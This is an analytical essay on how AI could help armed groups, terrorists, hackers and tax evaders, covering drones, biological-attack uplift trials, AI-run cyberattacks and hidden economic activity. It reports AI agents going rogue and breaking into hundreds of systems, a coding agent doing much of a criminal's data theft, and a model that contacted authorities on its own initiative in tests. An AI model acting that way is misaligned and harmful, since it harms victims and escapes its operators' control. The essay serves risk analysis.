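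The two studies differ partly because they asked different questions. Juelich asked about AI, while Adebayo examined all of ISWAP's technology, much of which leaves physical evidence. Soldiers can recover a crashed drone or a satellite terminal, but a conversation with a chatbot leaves nothing on the battlefield for them to find. The restrictions on access may also matter, because if only commanders and a small unit used AI, another researcher could interview a dozen ordinary fighters who knew nothing about it. "Unconfirmed" also means that the available evidence falls short of a certain standard, not that AI use was absent, and an interview study without documents or recovered devices could convince one researcher but not another.

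In Europe and North America, most of the evidence concerns individuals and small cells. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, an October 2026 analysis by ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, identifies at least eleven terrorist or extremist plots since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots played a part. In August, police arrested a teenager in Montreal over a suspected plan to attack a school, and they allege that he used AI in possible planning.

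Eleven plots in 22 months across two continents is one every two months, but we can infer little from that rate alone about whether AI caused any of them. As more people use chatbots for everyday tasks, more plotters will use them too, even if chatbots make no difference to the number of attacks. Police also learn about AI use mostly from suspects' devices and accounts. Plotters who leave long chat histories are therefore easier to count than those who destroy their phones or are never noticed, so the known cases are not a representative sample.

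The Hague center's separate review of 41 reports by European security services describes the terrorist threat as persistent rather than transformed. This is compatible with the Cambridge findings, because European services mostly report on threats within their own countries. A plotter there may be a teenager at home with no AI unit or foreign trainer, and usually no workshop. The reports might also lag behind events, because services only describe a change after they have seen it in enough investigations.

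CSIS examines how AI affects the results of terrorism as a whole. It expects the increase in lower-level attackers' competence to be modest, partly because untrained people often fail through stress or poor organization, whatever they have read. Juelich found that one insurgency adopted AI faster and more systematically than earlier studies had suggested. Both could be right, because armed groups can adopt AI quickly without becoming much more effective.

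Researchers disagree more about what this means for policy. Juelich wants governments to treat terrorist use of AI as a present and growing threat. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticize a "technological determinism" that portrays violent extremists as quick and skilled at adopting each new technology. The Boko Haram interviews weaken that criticism in one case, since both factions apparently adopted AI quickly. But they had help from abroad, and nobody has shown that most groups could do the same. CSIS describes the typical group as short of money and trained people.

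Propaganda is the only use of AI by armed groups that every account agrees on. CSIS cites reports that Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, a region centered on Afghanistan, has held AI courses for its media arm since 2023 and produced fake news bulletins with synthetic presenters. Using a synthetic presenter saves money and avoids exposing a real person to identification or arrest. Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told DW that jihadist uses of AI range from memes and TikTok dance videos to support for operational planning. More videos do not necessarily bring more recruits, because most propaganda fails and platforms remove some of it.

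AI could change which kinds of armed groups are worth forming. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (May 2026) describes how digital technology in the 1990s let global terrorist networks replace closely knit organizations. CSIS expects AI to reinforce the trend toward decentralized groups and lone attackers. In Boko Haram, by contrast, fighters could use AI only through their commanders. An isolated person may therefore need a group less, while a group that already has discipline and territory may use the same technology to strengthen its hierarchy.

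### Drones without much AI

Drones have changed the war around Lake Chad more visibly than chatbots have, though with little AI. In an attack with an ordinary commercial drone, a person steers it while watching the camera feed. With AI guidance, software on the drone recognizes a target or does some of the steering. Several separately piloted drones can arrive together in a coordinated attack, but in a swarm, many drones share information and divide the work among themselves, without a pilot for each one.

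The Institute for Security Studies describes an assault in which ISWAP used four drones carrying locally made grenades and injured at least five soldiers. It was the first known attack of its kind by a terrorist group in the region, and two more followed. ABC News' *A militant group in Nigeria ramps up homemade drones for attacks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 ISWAP had moved from looting drones to making them on a commercial scale in its own workshops, with specialist operators. allAfrica's account of the same research describes workshops that fit explosives to commercial drones, so at least some of these drones were probably converted rather than built from scratch.

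Adebayo thinks African governments have lost their monopoly on air power, and finds ISWAP's progress more significant because no foreign state sponsors it. A fighter with a grenade on a hobby drone is still far from having an air force, and in May 2026 US and Nigerian forces killed one of ISWAP's most senior leaders in a joint operation. But soldiers in remote bases now have to worry about attacks from the air, which they did not when only their own side could fly.

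Drones could also reduce casualties among jihadists while making their attacks more effective, according to an analyst in Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*, a republished BBC report. Héni Nsaibia of ACLED, which collects data on armed conflict, said that most drone attacks by the al-Qaeda affiliate JNIM in Mali and Burkina Faso had targeted the military and allied militias, though some had hit civilians, including in markets. ISWAP was known to have hit civilians with a drone only once, in a June 2025 attack that killed two herders and injured another in northern Cameroon.

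A drone program needs workshops, operators and regular supplies, all of which an army can look for. Adebayo has urged West African armies to strike the places where groups assemble and launch drones. Armies have bought handheld jammers and trained soldiers to use special radar, but slow procurement has held them back. In *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (October 2026), Allen argues that the greater availability of drones has given non-state actors an advantage, and that African governments need several layers of defense.

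AI guidance might reduce a group's need for skilled drone pilots and make jamming less effective. CSIS warns that terrorists could add it with off-the-shelf software, and notes that the war in Ukraine has sped up the development of AI for drones. The reported ISWAP attacks did not require AI guidance. Swarms would be a much larger step, because the drones would have to coordinate reliably when conditions changed. Armed groups could wait for someone else to sell a finished swarming system, as they did with the drones themselves.

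### Coups and people who don't know what they have joined

Bullock and colleagues describe an AI-assisted coup in which many participants do not know what they are taking part in. This is conjecture, and there is no publicly known case. If such a coup worked, it would weaken Shapiro's dilemma, because people who don't know about a plot cannot betray it. The leader could direct a large organization while only a few members, or perhaps only the leader, knew that it existed.

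People have tricked others into political violence without AI. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, in a Malaysian airport. They said they believed they were filming a prank for a television show, and the men who recruited them had paid them to rehearse with harmless pranks. Deceiving the two women took several organizers a good deal of time and personal attention. An AI agent could in principle give that much attention to hundreds of people at once, with a different plausible explanation for each.

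Splitting a plot into smaller and more innocent tasks would make it less likely to be reported only if each person's chance of reporting it falls by a larger factor than the number of people rises. Suppose 50 people each do one task and each has a 2% chance of working out the purpose and reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If the organizer divides the work among 500 people and each person's chance falls to 0.2%, the result is almost the same, at 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or 37%. Splitting the work also creates more messages and more ways for a task to go wrong, and people who don't know the purpose can't sensibly fix a mistake.

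Coup plotters face a further problem because the purpose of a coup becomes obvious once it begins. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, some soldiers detained by police said their officers had told them they were on an exercise. That explanation may get soldiers out of the barracks and onto a bridge, but they are less likely to believe it once a crowd is shouting that they are overthrowing the government. Each soldier then has to decide whether to obey. The senior plotters, who knew the plan, coordinated partly through a WhatsApp group, and their messages later became public, much as Zawahiri's complaint about the accounts did.

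Undecided soldiers tend to join the side they expect to win, so AI might influence a coup more through false information than through secret task lists. Plotters could broadcast a fake video of a general declaring support, and a government could broadcast one of a general opposing the coup. Doubt about whether a video is real can also become part of the case for a coup, as it did in Gabon. President Ali Bongo appeared in a strange New Year video after a long illness, and some opponents suspected that it was a deepfake. A week later, in January 2019, soldiers attempted a coup and cited the address as a reason to doubt that Bongo could govern. The coup failed within hours, and nobody established that the video was fake.

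Automated weapons could also make conspiracies easier. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation makes rulers less dependent on soldiers, and the same reasoning applies to plotters inside the government or the army. If a few systems controlled much of the force, the plotters would have to win over fewer people. This too is conjecture, and the danger comes more from insiders with lawful access than from outside armed groups.

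Unwitting help seems more plausible in a long insurgency than in a coup, where the purpose of the work becomes obvious all at once. A driver can deliver a parcel, or a translator can work on a document, without learning who needs it. ISWAP already places covert agents among civilians to gather intelligence and handle logistics, and AI agents might one day recruit some of that help online through small paid errands. But an insurgency lasts for years, so even a small monthly chance that some helper grows suspicious adds up. The group would also still need knowing participants to hold a village or attack a base.

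## Could AI let a small group do damage once reserved for states?

Most armed groups use guns and bombs, which usually kill a few people at a time. A biological weapon could kill many thousands, but making one has taken laboratories, specialists and years of steady funding, so governments have run nearly all serious programs.

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the cult as having limited expertise and warns that similar groups could do far worse with AI. But Aum was unusually well equipped for a small group, with trained scientists, a purpose-built chemical plant and a great deal of money. Even so, its earlier attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, in one case because it had used a nearly harmless vaccine strain of anthrax.

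### The stages of an attack

For an attack like this to succeed, someone has to want it, know how to do it, get the materials, have the manual skill to make the weapon, carry out the attack and avoid detection until then. Failure at any stage can stop it. Let *k*, *m*, *h*, *e* and *d* be a determined attacker's chances of getting past knowledge, materials, hands-on skill, execution and detection, each assuming success at the others before it. The chance of a successful attack is then

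*k* × *m* × *h* × *e* × *d*.

Suppose these chances are 10%, 50%, 10%, 20% and 50%. The attacker then succeeds about once in 2,000 tries. If AI raises the first figure, *k*, from 10% to 90% by explaining what to do, the chance of success rises ninefold, to about one in 220. But if nobody will sell the attacker an essential material, *m* is zero, and so is the chance of success, however good the explanation. AI also does little for an attacker who already knows what to do. If *k* starts at 90%, perfect advice can raise the chance of success by only about a tenth.

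AI might help at more than one stage. Chan suggests that it could help attackers disperse a pathogen, a step that would otherwise be a key bottleneck. Qi replies that the serious risks come from combinations of factors, such as AI design tools, weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders. That fits the formula, in which moderate improvements at several stages multiply. Doubling the chance of success at each of three stages makes overall success eight times as likely.

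The stages only cover what happens once somebody attempts an attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, their success rate and their severity. AI could increase the number of attempts without making any of them more likely to succeed, for example by convincing people that a hopeless plan will work.

### From ten capable attackers to 100

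Suppose 10,000 people want to commit mass murder with a biological weapon, but only 0.1% of them, or ten people, know enough to make a workable plan and act on it. If AI raised that share to 1%, 100 people could act. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that few people have both the intent and the know-how, which is why the starting share is small. AI could give the know-how to more of the people who have the intent.

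If AI makes ten times as many people capable of planning a biological attack, the number of successful attacks may rise by much less. Suppose the original ten are experienced biologists, each with a 5% chance of getting past the remaining stages. They would carry out 0.5 successful attacks on average. If the 90 newcomers were equally good, the average would rise to 5. But people who needed a chatbot to make the plan are probably worse in the laboratory too. If each newcomer has a 0.1% chance of success, all 90 together add only 0.09, which raises the average to 0.59, an increase of 18%.

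This is somewhat reassuring, but the newcomers remain. If better laboratory robots or a more patient AI instructor later raised the newcomers' chance of success to 5%, the average would rise from 0.59 to 5, even if no one else wanted to commit mass murder. A remaining bottleneck can therefore hide most of AI's effect until something removes it. Until then, the police could notice 90 more people, many of whom would make beginners' mistakes.

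### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

The largest published trial of hands-on skill is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks that imitated the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The rest could use only the web. Everyone worked alone, and nobody told them which methods or materials to use.

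Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only web access (6.6%). Because only nine people finished, the trial could not measure the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the web-only group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69% compared with 55%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

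Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They combined all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. The AI models might have doubled novices' chances of success in the laboratory or not improved them, but they probably did not increase those chances tenfold.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or avoid detection. But a real group could take more than eight weeks, work together and pay someone for help. Five people finished without AI, so inexperience was not an absolute barrier even before chatbots.

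Participants with AI became less convinced over the weeks that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial used models from mid-2025. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organization RAND, reanalyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Bad advice therefore held the novices back, as well as their lack of practice. Models from 2026 give more accurate advice, which suggests that the trial underestimates what a novice could do with AI today. The size of the underestimate is unclear because the reanalysis graded the advice but did not test it in a laboratory.

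SecureBio's scientists also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. Biologists use the term tacit knowledge for skills that people learn by practice and find hard to write down, such as judging whether a dish of cells looks healthy. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills, which many students learn at university. In the trial, though, 144 of 153 people failed to complete the core tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, so even basic skills seem to take more than eight weeks to learn alone.

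### What paper trials and thresholds can show

AI helps novices much more with biology on a computer than in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. The gap between this and the laboratory figure of 1.4 is roughly what one would expect from the stages, since AI supplies knowledge more easily than practice.

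The review adds that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. If so, trials of novices could miss the people AI helps most. Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it, but few of their participants had much experience.

AI companies run similar trials before releasing a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the US company Reflection, describes one in which novices wrote plans for recreating a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or the open-weight model Kimi K3. Graders checked each plan for 14 things it would need to succeed in a laboratory, but nobody tested the plans there. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, the sample was small, and one participant's result was far from the others.

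Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. Comparing the two models cannot show this on its own, because their results could be similar whether both helped equally or neither helped. The trial would also need a group without AI.

Comparing a new model with one that anyone can already download shows only whether releasing the new one increases the risk. But small increases can add up. If each release helps novices 20% more than the last, every company can honestly report a small marginal risk, yet after five releases novices get 2.5 times as much help as at the start.

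The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids this problem by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could help experts create a highly dangerous new threat.

A company may treat a model as having reached a threshold before anyone has shown a novice using it to make a weapon. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a similar threshold. In a small trial, people with access to the model had written plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet. Taking precautions before there is proof is sensible when a mistake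 could do so much harm, but it means that a model's classification reflects the company's caution as well as the model's ability. Someone with a better plan also still has to carry it out, and may be stopped at a later stage, for instance if a company that sells DNA refuses the order.

### Hacking a government

A hacker needs few physical materials and can fail thousands of times without losing much. Suppose an AI-run attack has only a 0.1% chance of getting into a given public office. Someone who tries it on 5,000 offices will get into five on average, and has a better than 99% chance of getting into at least one. An obstacle that stops nearly every attempt therefore protects much less against hacking than against biological attacks, where a failed attempt may waste months of work and lead to an arrest.

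Criminals could do serious damage to a state without AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, an extortion gang called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other public bodies, disrupting taxes and customs so badly that the president declared a national emergency. Leaked messages showed that Conti had dozens of paid staff. The main change AI has made so far may be that one person can do work that once took a gang like this.

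Anthropic described such a case in its August 2025 threat report. A criminal used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent did much of the hacking, helped choose which data to steal and suggested how much money to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic closed the criminal's accounts.

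In February 2026 the company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican public bodies, including taxpayer and voter records. Anthropic banned the hacker's accounts. The national electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, both on Gambit's list of victims, said they had found no breach of their systems. Nobody has publicly identified the hacker, so a connection to a government is possible.

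In both cases the attacker stole data but did not shut down a public service, so neither attack caused as much visible harm as Conti did. The cases are better evidence that AI lets fewer people carry out an attack than that it makes the worst attacks more harmful. Public reports probably miss many cases, because an AI company can see misuse only by its own customers, and no such company monitors a criminal running an open-weight model.

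Some of the most capable AI-run hacking has come from states. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and said that AI did most of the work with only occasional human decisions. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it benefits if the threat looks urgent. These operations add to a state's power and are not evidence of what criminals have done, though the 2025 campaign used a commercial product that criminals can also buy.

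AI agents have also broken into the systems of public bodies without a criminal or spy directing them. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that in 2026 agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google went rogue and broke into hundreds of systems belonging to businesses and public bodies in the United States and Australia. A hostile user could presumably direct similar abilities at a chosen target.

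### A lag of six to seven months

Closing a criminal's account achieves little once open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) bases that figure on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that had the best score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills. By this estimate, hacking skills that appeared in closed models in October 2026 would reach open-weight models around April or May 2027.

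Britain's AI Security Institute got a similar result with different tests. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks. Kimi, whose weights were released in November 2026, performed about as well as Mythos, a closed model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

The safety this lag provides depends on how public bodies use it. A national tax office with a security team might fix its most serious weaknesses in six months, but a small town's computers may have gone without updates for years. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the weakness was. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 for each of six releases.

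The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, no longer expect to keep such abilities away from attackers. In June 2026, they warned that AI is making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated (Uren 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). They urged organizations to prepare, partly because attackers can now exploit a weakness sooner after it is discovered.

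In October 2026 developers disclosed so many critical weaknesses in common software that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats this as the point when AI's cyber risks started to become real, but also as a sign that more people are finding and repairing weaknesses. A disclosed weakness has not necessarily been used in an attack, and the number of disclosures would rise even if only defenders were using AI. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from this depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much a given investment helps one side compared with the other.

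### Do many people want to do this?

All these estimates depend on how many people want to cause mass harm. The 10,000 in the earlier example was hypothetical, and skeptics think the true number is tiny. Terrorists usually want attention, territory or concessions, and a plague could kill their own supporters. Those who do want to kill many strangers have simpler methods, such as the rented truck one man used to kill 86 people in Nice in 2016.

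The Combating Terrorism Center draws on history to argue for skepticism. Terrorists have tended to choose technologies that are cheap, easy to get, reliable and easy to adapt, and many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. Someone who could kill dozens of people with a gun gains little from AI instruction in biology, because the experiment would probably fail.

If the skeptics are right about motives, AI may do more to improve ordinary attacks than to create extraordinary ones. According to Juelich, the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the electrical grid. Planning is only one stage of an attack, but bombs require less specialized skill than pathogens, so a good plan probably brings a bomber closer to success than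 it would a bioterrorist. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should take conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

AI could greatly increase the expected deaths from biological attacks even if very few people want to commit mass murder. Suppose only ten people want to cause a pandemic, AI raises the share who are able to act from 0.1% to 1%, and each capable person has a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.0005 to 0.005. If one attack would kill a million people, expected deaths rise from 500 to 5,000. Both estimates of expected deaths would be ten times lower if an attack killed a tenth as many people or were a tenth as likely to succeed. The calculation shows why the risk deserves attention, but it can't be used to measure the risk because nobody knows these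 inputs to within a factor of ten.

Past attacks are also an imperfect guide to what people will want. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. Some people may have chosen guns because they had no realistic way to do anything worse, and a new option could change their plans. But this argument would justify fear of almost anything that has never happened. It is most persuasive where there is some evidence that people want mass-casualty weapons, as with Aum's repeated attempts or the former Boko Haram members who said they were open to them.

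### Predicting the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, starts from the premise that such an attack has already happened and examines what mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments made it possible. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur.

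Stephen Casper, one of the authors, told Pazzanese that a "major" event would be a terrorist incident that caused more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds resemble those in some laws on advanced AI. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

An attack with a downloaded model would support that forecast, while one through a well-protected closed model would count against it. In the second case, for instance, the attackers might have asked only innocent-looking questions, and the company's monitoring might have met the best standard of the time. But any safeguard will look poor after it has failed to stop a massacre, so for a fair test someone would have to rate each company's safeguards before the attack.

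Investigators would also have to decide whether AI enabled the attack or the attacker merely used it. Suppose a bombing kills 60 people, and investigators find that the bomber had asked a chatbot questions that a video had already answered. The attack would meet the threshold for deaths, but AI would have given the bomber almost no help. A bombing would also fall outside the three kinds of attack that the Belfer Center studies, however much AI had helped. If the first major AI-enabled attack were a bombing or a drone strike, the individual predictions might still hold, but the focus on cyber, biological and chemical weapons would look too narrow.

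The damage threshold may be easier to reach than the death threshold. A 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, though there is no public evidence that AI did much of the work. The hackers appear to have been criminals rather than terrorists, so the hack would not have counted even if AI had done all of it. A similar attack with a political motive would count, even without any deaths.

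Years without a major attack would support the skeptics, though they would not disprove predictions about what the first one will look like. The support would be especially strong if open-weight models kept improving and trials showed that novices could now finish the laboratory work. People would then have had the means to attack without using them, which would be much better evidence about intent than anything available today.

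## How could AI hide economic activity from governments?

Many people would like to pay less tax, but governments in rich countries still collect most of what is owed, largely because employers, banks and pension funds report people's earnings to the tax office. AI could undermine this system by letting a large business run with only two or three people who know its true accounts. It could also produce fake documents, companies and payments faster than officials can check them, though much of the writing on that danger is still forecast.

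### Why most people pay their taxes

The best evidence comes from a Danish study, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), which used a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly checked a random half and deliberately left the rest unchecked. The next year, randomly chosen people in both groups received letters threatening an audit.

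The 2010 working paper *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* reports that the audits found evasion rates of 0.3% for income reported by a third party and 37% for self-reported income. A Danish teacher who repairs bicycles at weekends can leave the repair income off a tax return, but can't easily hide the salary because the school has already reported it.

Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall evasion rate was roughly

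0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% = 2.1%.

If that 95% fell to 75% and people cheated on the newly unreported income as much as on the old, the rate would rise to about 9.5% without anyone becoming less honest.

The experiment randomized audits but not reporting, so it can't prove that reporting caused the whole gap, because people who mean to cheat may choose trades that pay in cash. Auditors also miss some hidden income, so 37% is probably too low. The United States shows the same pattern. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites US tax authority findings of evasion rates of 56% where there was little or no reporting and less than 5% where there was a lot.

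### Why a large firm can't keep false books

An employer and its staff could agree to report lower wages and share the tax savings. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez built a model to explain why large firms rarely do this. A large firm needs accurate records to run, and many employees see them. Any one of those employees might reveal the true figures after a quarrel, out of conscience or by mistake.

If each of *N* insiders has a chance *ε* of disclosing the fraud, and these chances are independent, the secret holds with probability

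(1 − *ε*)^*N*.

If each insider independently has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance that nobody leaks it is about 13% with 100 insiders (0.98¹⁰⁰) and about 94% with three (0.98³).

The firm then compares the tax it saves with the penalty it risks. For every dollar of tax evaded, it saves a dollar, but if someone talks it has to pay the dollar back plus a fine of *θ*. On average, evasion pays only if

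(1 − *ε*)^*N* > *θ* ÷ (1 + *θ*).

If the fine equals the evaded tax, a firm gains by cheating only when its chance of being caught is below one half. If each insider has a 2% chance of exposing the fraud, a firm with 34 insiders would still gain by cheating, and one with 35 would not. The tax office therefore doesn't need frequent audits or severe fines to deter firms with enough insiders, which is consistent with most rich countries having neither.

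Rewards for informers make secrecy harder still. Kleven and colleagues note that the US tax authority pays informers 15–30% of the money it recovers in large cases. If everyone in a firm shares the evaded tax equally, an insider gains by informing once the reward exceeds their share. A 15% reward therefore gives insiders a reason to inform in any group of seven or more, and a 30% reward does so in any group of four or more, though a group of three could still keep the secret.

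Fraud is easier to hide when fewer people know about it, and large companies already exploit this. When they evade tax, they tend to use illegal shelters that only a few accountants understand, rather than underreport the wages of ordinary staff.

The model fits the broad facts. In random audits of Danish firms, detected evasion fell steeply as the number of employees rose. Countries where more people work in firms with at least ten employees also collect more tax. But these are correlations, and countries with large firms also tend to have capable tax offices.

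### A firm staffed by AI

Kleven and colleagues wrote before AI agents existed, so applying their model to AI is an inference. Suppose a design company with 100 employees replaces 97 of them with AI agents without losing sales. By the earlier figures, its chance of keeping a tax fraud secret rises from 13% to 94%. The real chance could be higher, because the three remaining people are likely to be the owners, who gain the most from the fraud.

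Under the model, this could also matter beyond a few dishonest firms. A firm has to stay small to evade tax safely, and small firms usually produce less per person. Once the lost output costs more than the tax would, the owners prefer to grow and pay the tax. If AI lets three people do the work of 100, owners no longer have to choose between high output and evading tax.

The 13% figure depends heavily on the assumption that insiders act independently. Suppose that in half of all firms nobody would ever talk, while in the other half each insider has a 4% chance of talking. The average chance is still 2%, but a firm with 100 insiders now keeps its secret about 51% of the time. A family firm or a gang that punishes informers may therefore hide a lot despite its size, so the gain from replacing people with AI would be smaller than the simple calculation implies.

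AI agents can also report their owner's fraud, and if one copy of a model would do so, the other copies probably would too. In 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4, given email access and told to act boldly, sometimes contacted the authorities about serious wrongdoing that the testers had invented. An owner who worried about this could switch to a different model, which is easier than replacing an entire workforce.

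If a firm uses AI agents to hide business from the government, the company that supplies the model may keep logs of everything the agents did, just as chatbot providers hold records of what armed groups asked. Such a log could contain the firm's whole second set of accounts, while a disgruntled bookkeeper might remember only a few suspicious invoices. The firm can avoid the supplier's logs by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but its bank and customers may still have evidence of its transactions.

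Customers are an especially good source of information about a company's sales where there is a value-added tax. Each business pays tax on its sales minus its purchases, so a buyer wants its purchases recorded even though the seller might prefer to leave the sale out. If the design company sells to a supermarket chain, the chain will report the invoice, but members of the public who buy its birthday cards have no reason to report their purchases.

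Payment companies may also report a firm's sales. Suppose one has a 90% chance of telling the tax office about the design company's sales. The fraud then stays hidden only about 9% of the time (0.94 × 0.1), even though the three owners are no more likely to report it. AI makes it much harder for governments to learn about a firm from insiders, but its effect on tax depends on how much outsiders still report.

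How easily income can be hidden also depends on who earns it. If AI moves income from salaried employees to thousands of tiny owner-run firms, third-party reporting will cover less of the economy. If the income goes to a few technology giants, they will find it hard to keep false books because many insiders could expose them. They may still pay little tax by lawfully booking profits in tax havens, as Carvalho expects.

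### Evasion, avoidance and privacy

A plumber who leaves cash jobs off a tax return is evading tax, which is a crime. One who pays the legal maximum into a pension to reduce the tax bill is avoiding tax, which is legal. A plumber who declares all income but doesn't want the neighbors to know the amount wants only privacy.

AI is likely to help with all three. Chatbots can now give some good tax advice to people who could never afford an accountant. That may reduce government revenue, but it doesn't hide anyone's finances, since every claim is on the tax return. Lawmakers who dislike the result can change the rule. The boundary of legitimate tax planning is disputed in places, because courts in many countries reject arrangements whose only purpose is to save tax.

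People can also have good reasons to hide money from a government. An opposition newspaper or a political prisoner's family may need donations that the secret police can't trace. The tools that protect them also work for drug dealers, and an investigator usually can't tell from a concealed payment alone whether it is a donation like these or drug money.

Money launderers hide where money came from. Some declare it and pay tax, because a tax return makes drug profits look like a restaurant's takings. Sanctions evaders mainly hide who is buying or selling. Both give officials a false record, which can be worse than no record because nobody then looks for the real one.

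### False papers and people who don't exist

The best-documented use of AI for concealment is forging documents and creating synthetic identities (invented people, often built partly from stolen details). *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a paper for the British defense think tank RUSI, describes how North Korea uses both to place remote IT workers in foreign companies. The UN ordered countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. North Korea then had thousands of people, mostly based in China, Russia and Southeast Asia, apply for remote jobs under false names. The US government estimated that one worker could earn up to $300,000 a year.

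The first workers relied on false papers and software that disguised their location. As employers grew warier, the workers began to use AI to write résumés and cover letters, invent online personas and change their faces during live video interviews. These workers serve a government, so this is a case of one state hiding from others. But criminals can copy the method because it uses commercial products and doesn't require an embassy.

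The scheme also needed people in the United States to receive the workers' laptops. AI can't do that, although it can make an applicant's face more convincing. A US court sent an American woman to prison for helping North Korean workers appear to be in the country, which got them jobs at 309 companies.

Banks face the same problem when customers open accounts online. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, collected cases from national authorities in *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (December 2025). In one country, criminals combined their own details with those of people whose documents they had stolen, and used the resulting identities to get past facial recognition and open bank accounts. In another, the organizers of an investment fraud used deepfakes to pass the checks on the crypto wallets that received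 the money.

*Fighting Tech-Fueled Crime*, an International Monetary Fund article (El Khoury, 2025), likewise lists AI-generated identities and fake documents among the tools criminals use to deceive banks. None of these accounts shows how common the practice is. AML Intelligence (2026), a trade publication, reports that FATF's July 2026 update on crypto-assets describes criminal misuse of AI as "growing at scale", with deepfakes and synthetic identities among the examples.

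Arnold predicts that AI will produce more false invoices, shipping papers and certificates than investigators can check. That is plausible where they check a document only by reading it. It is much less plausible where an official can look up a certificate in the issuer's register, because a forged certificate won't be listed there, however convincing it looks.

Similarities between fakes can also expose forgers who work in bulk. FATF describes a bank that asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises. The shopfront and interior closely resembled the background of a fake the bank had already received from another high-risk customer. The bank concluded that the company's business was probably fictitious.

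### Layers of shell companies

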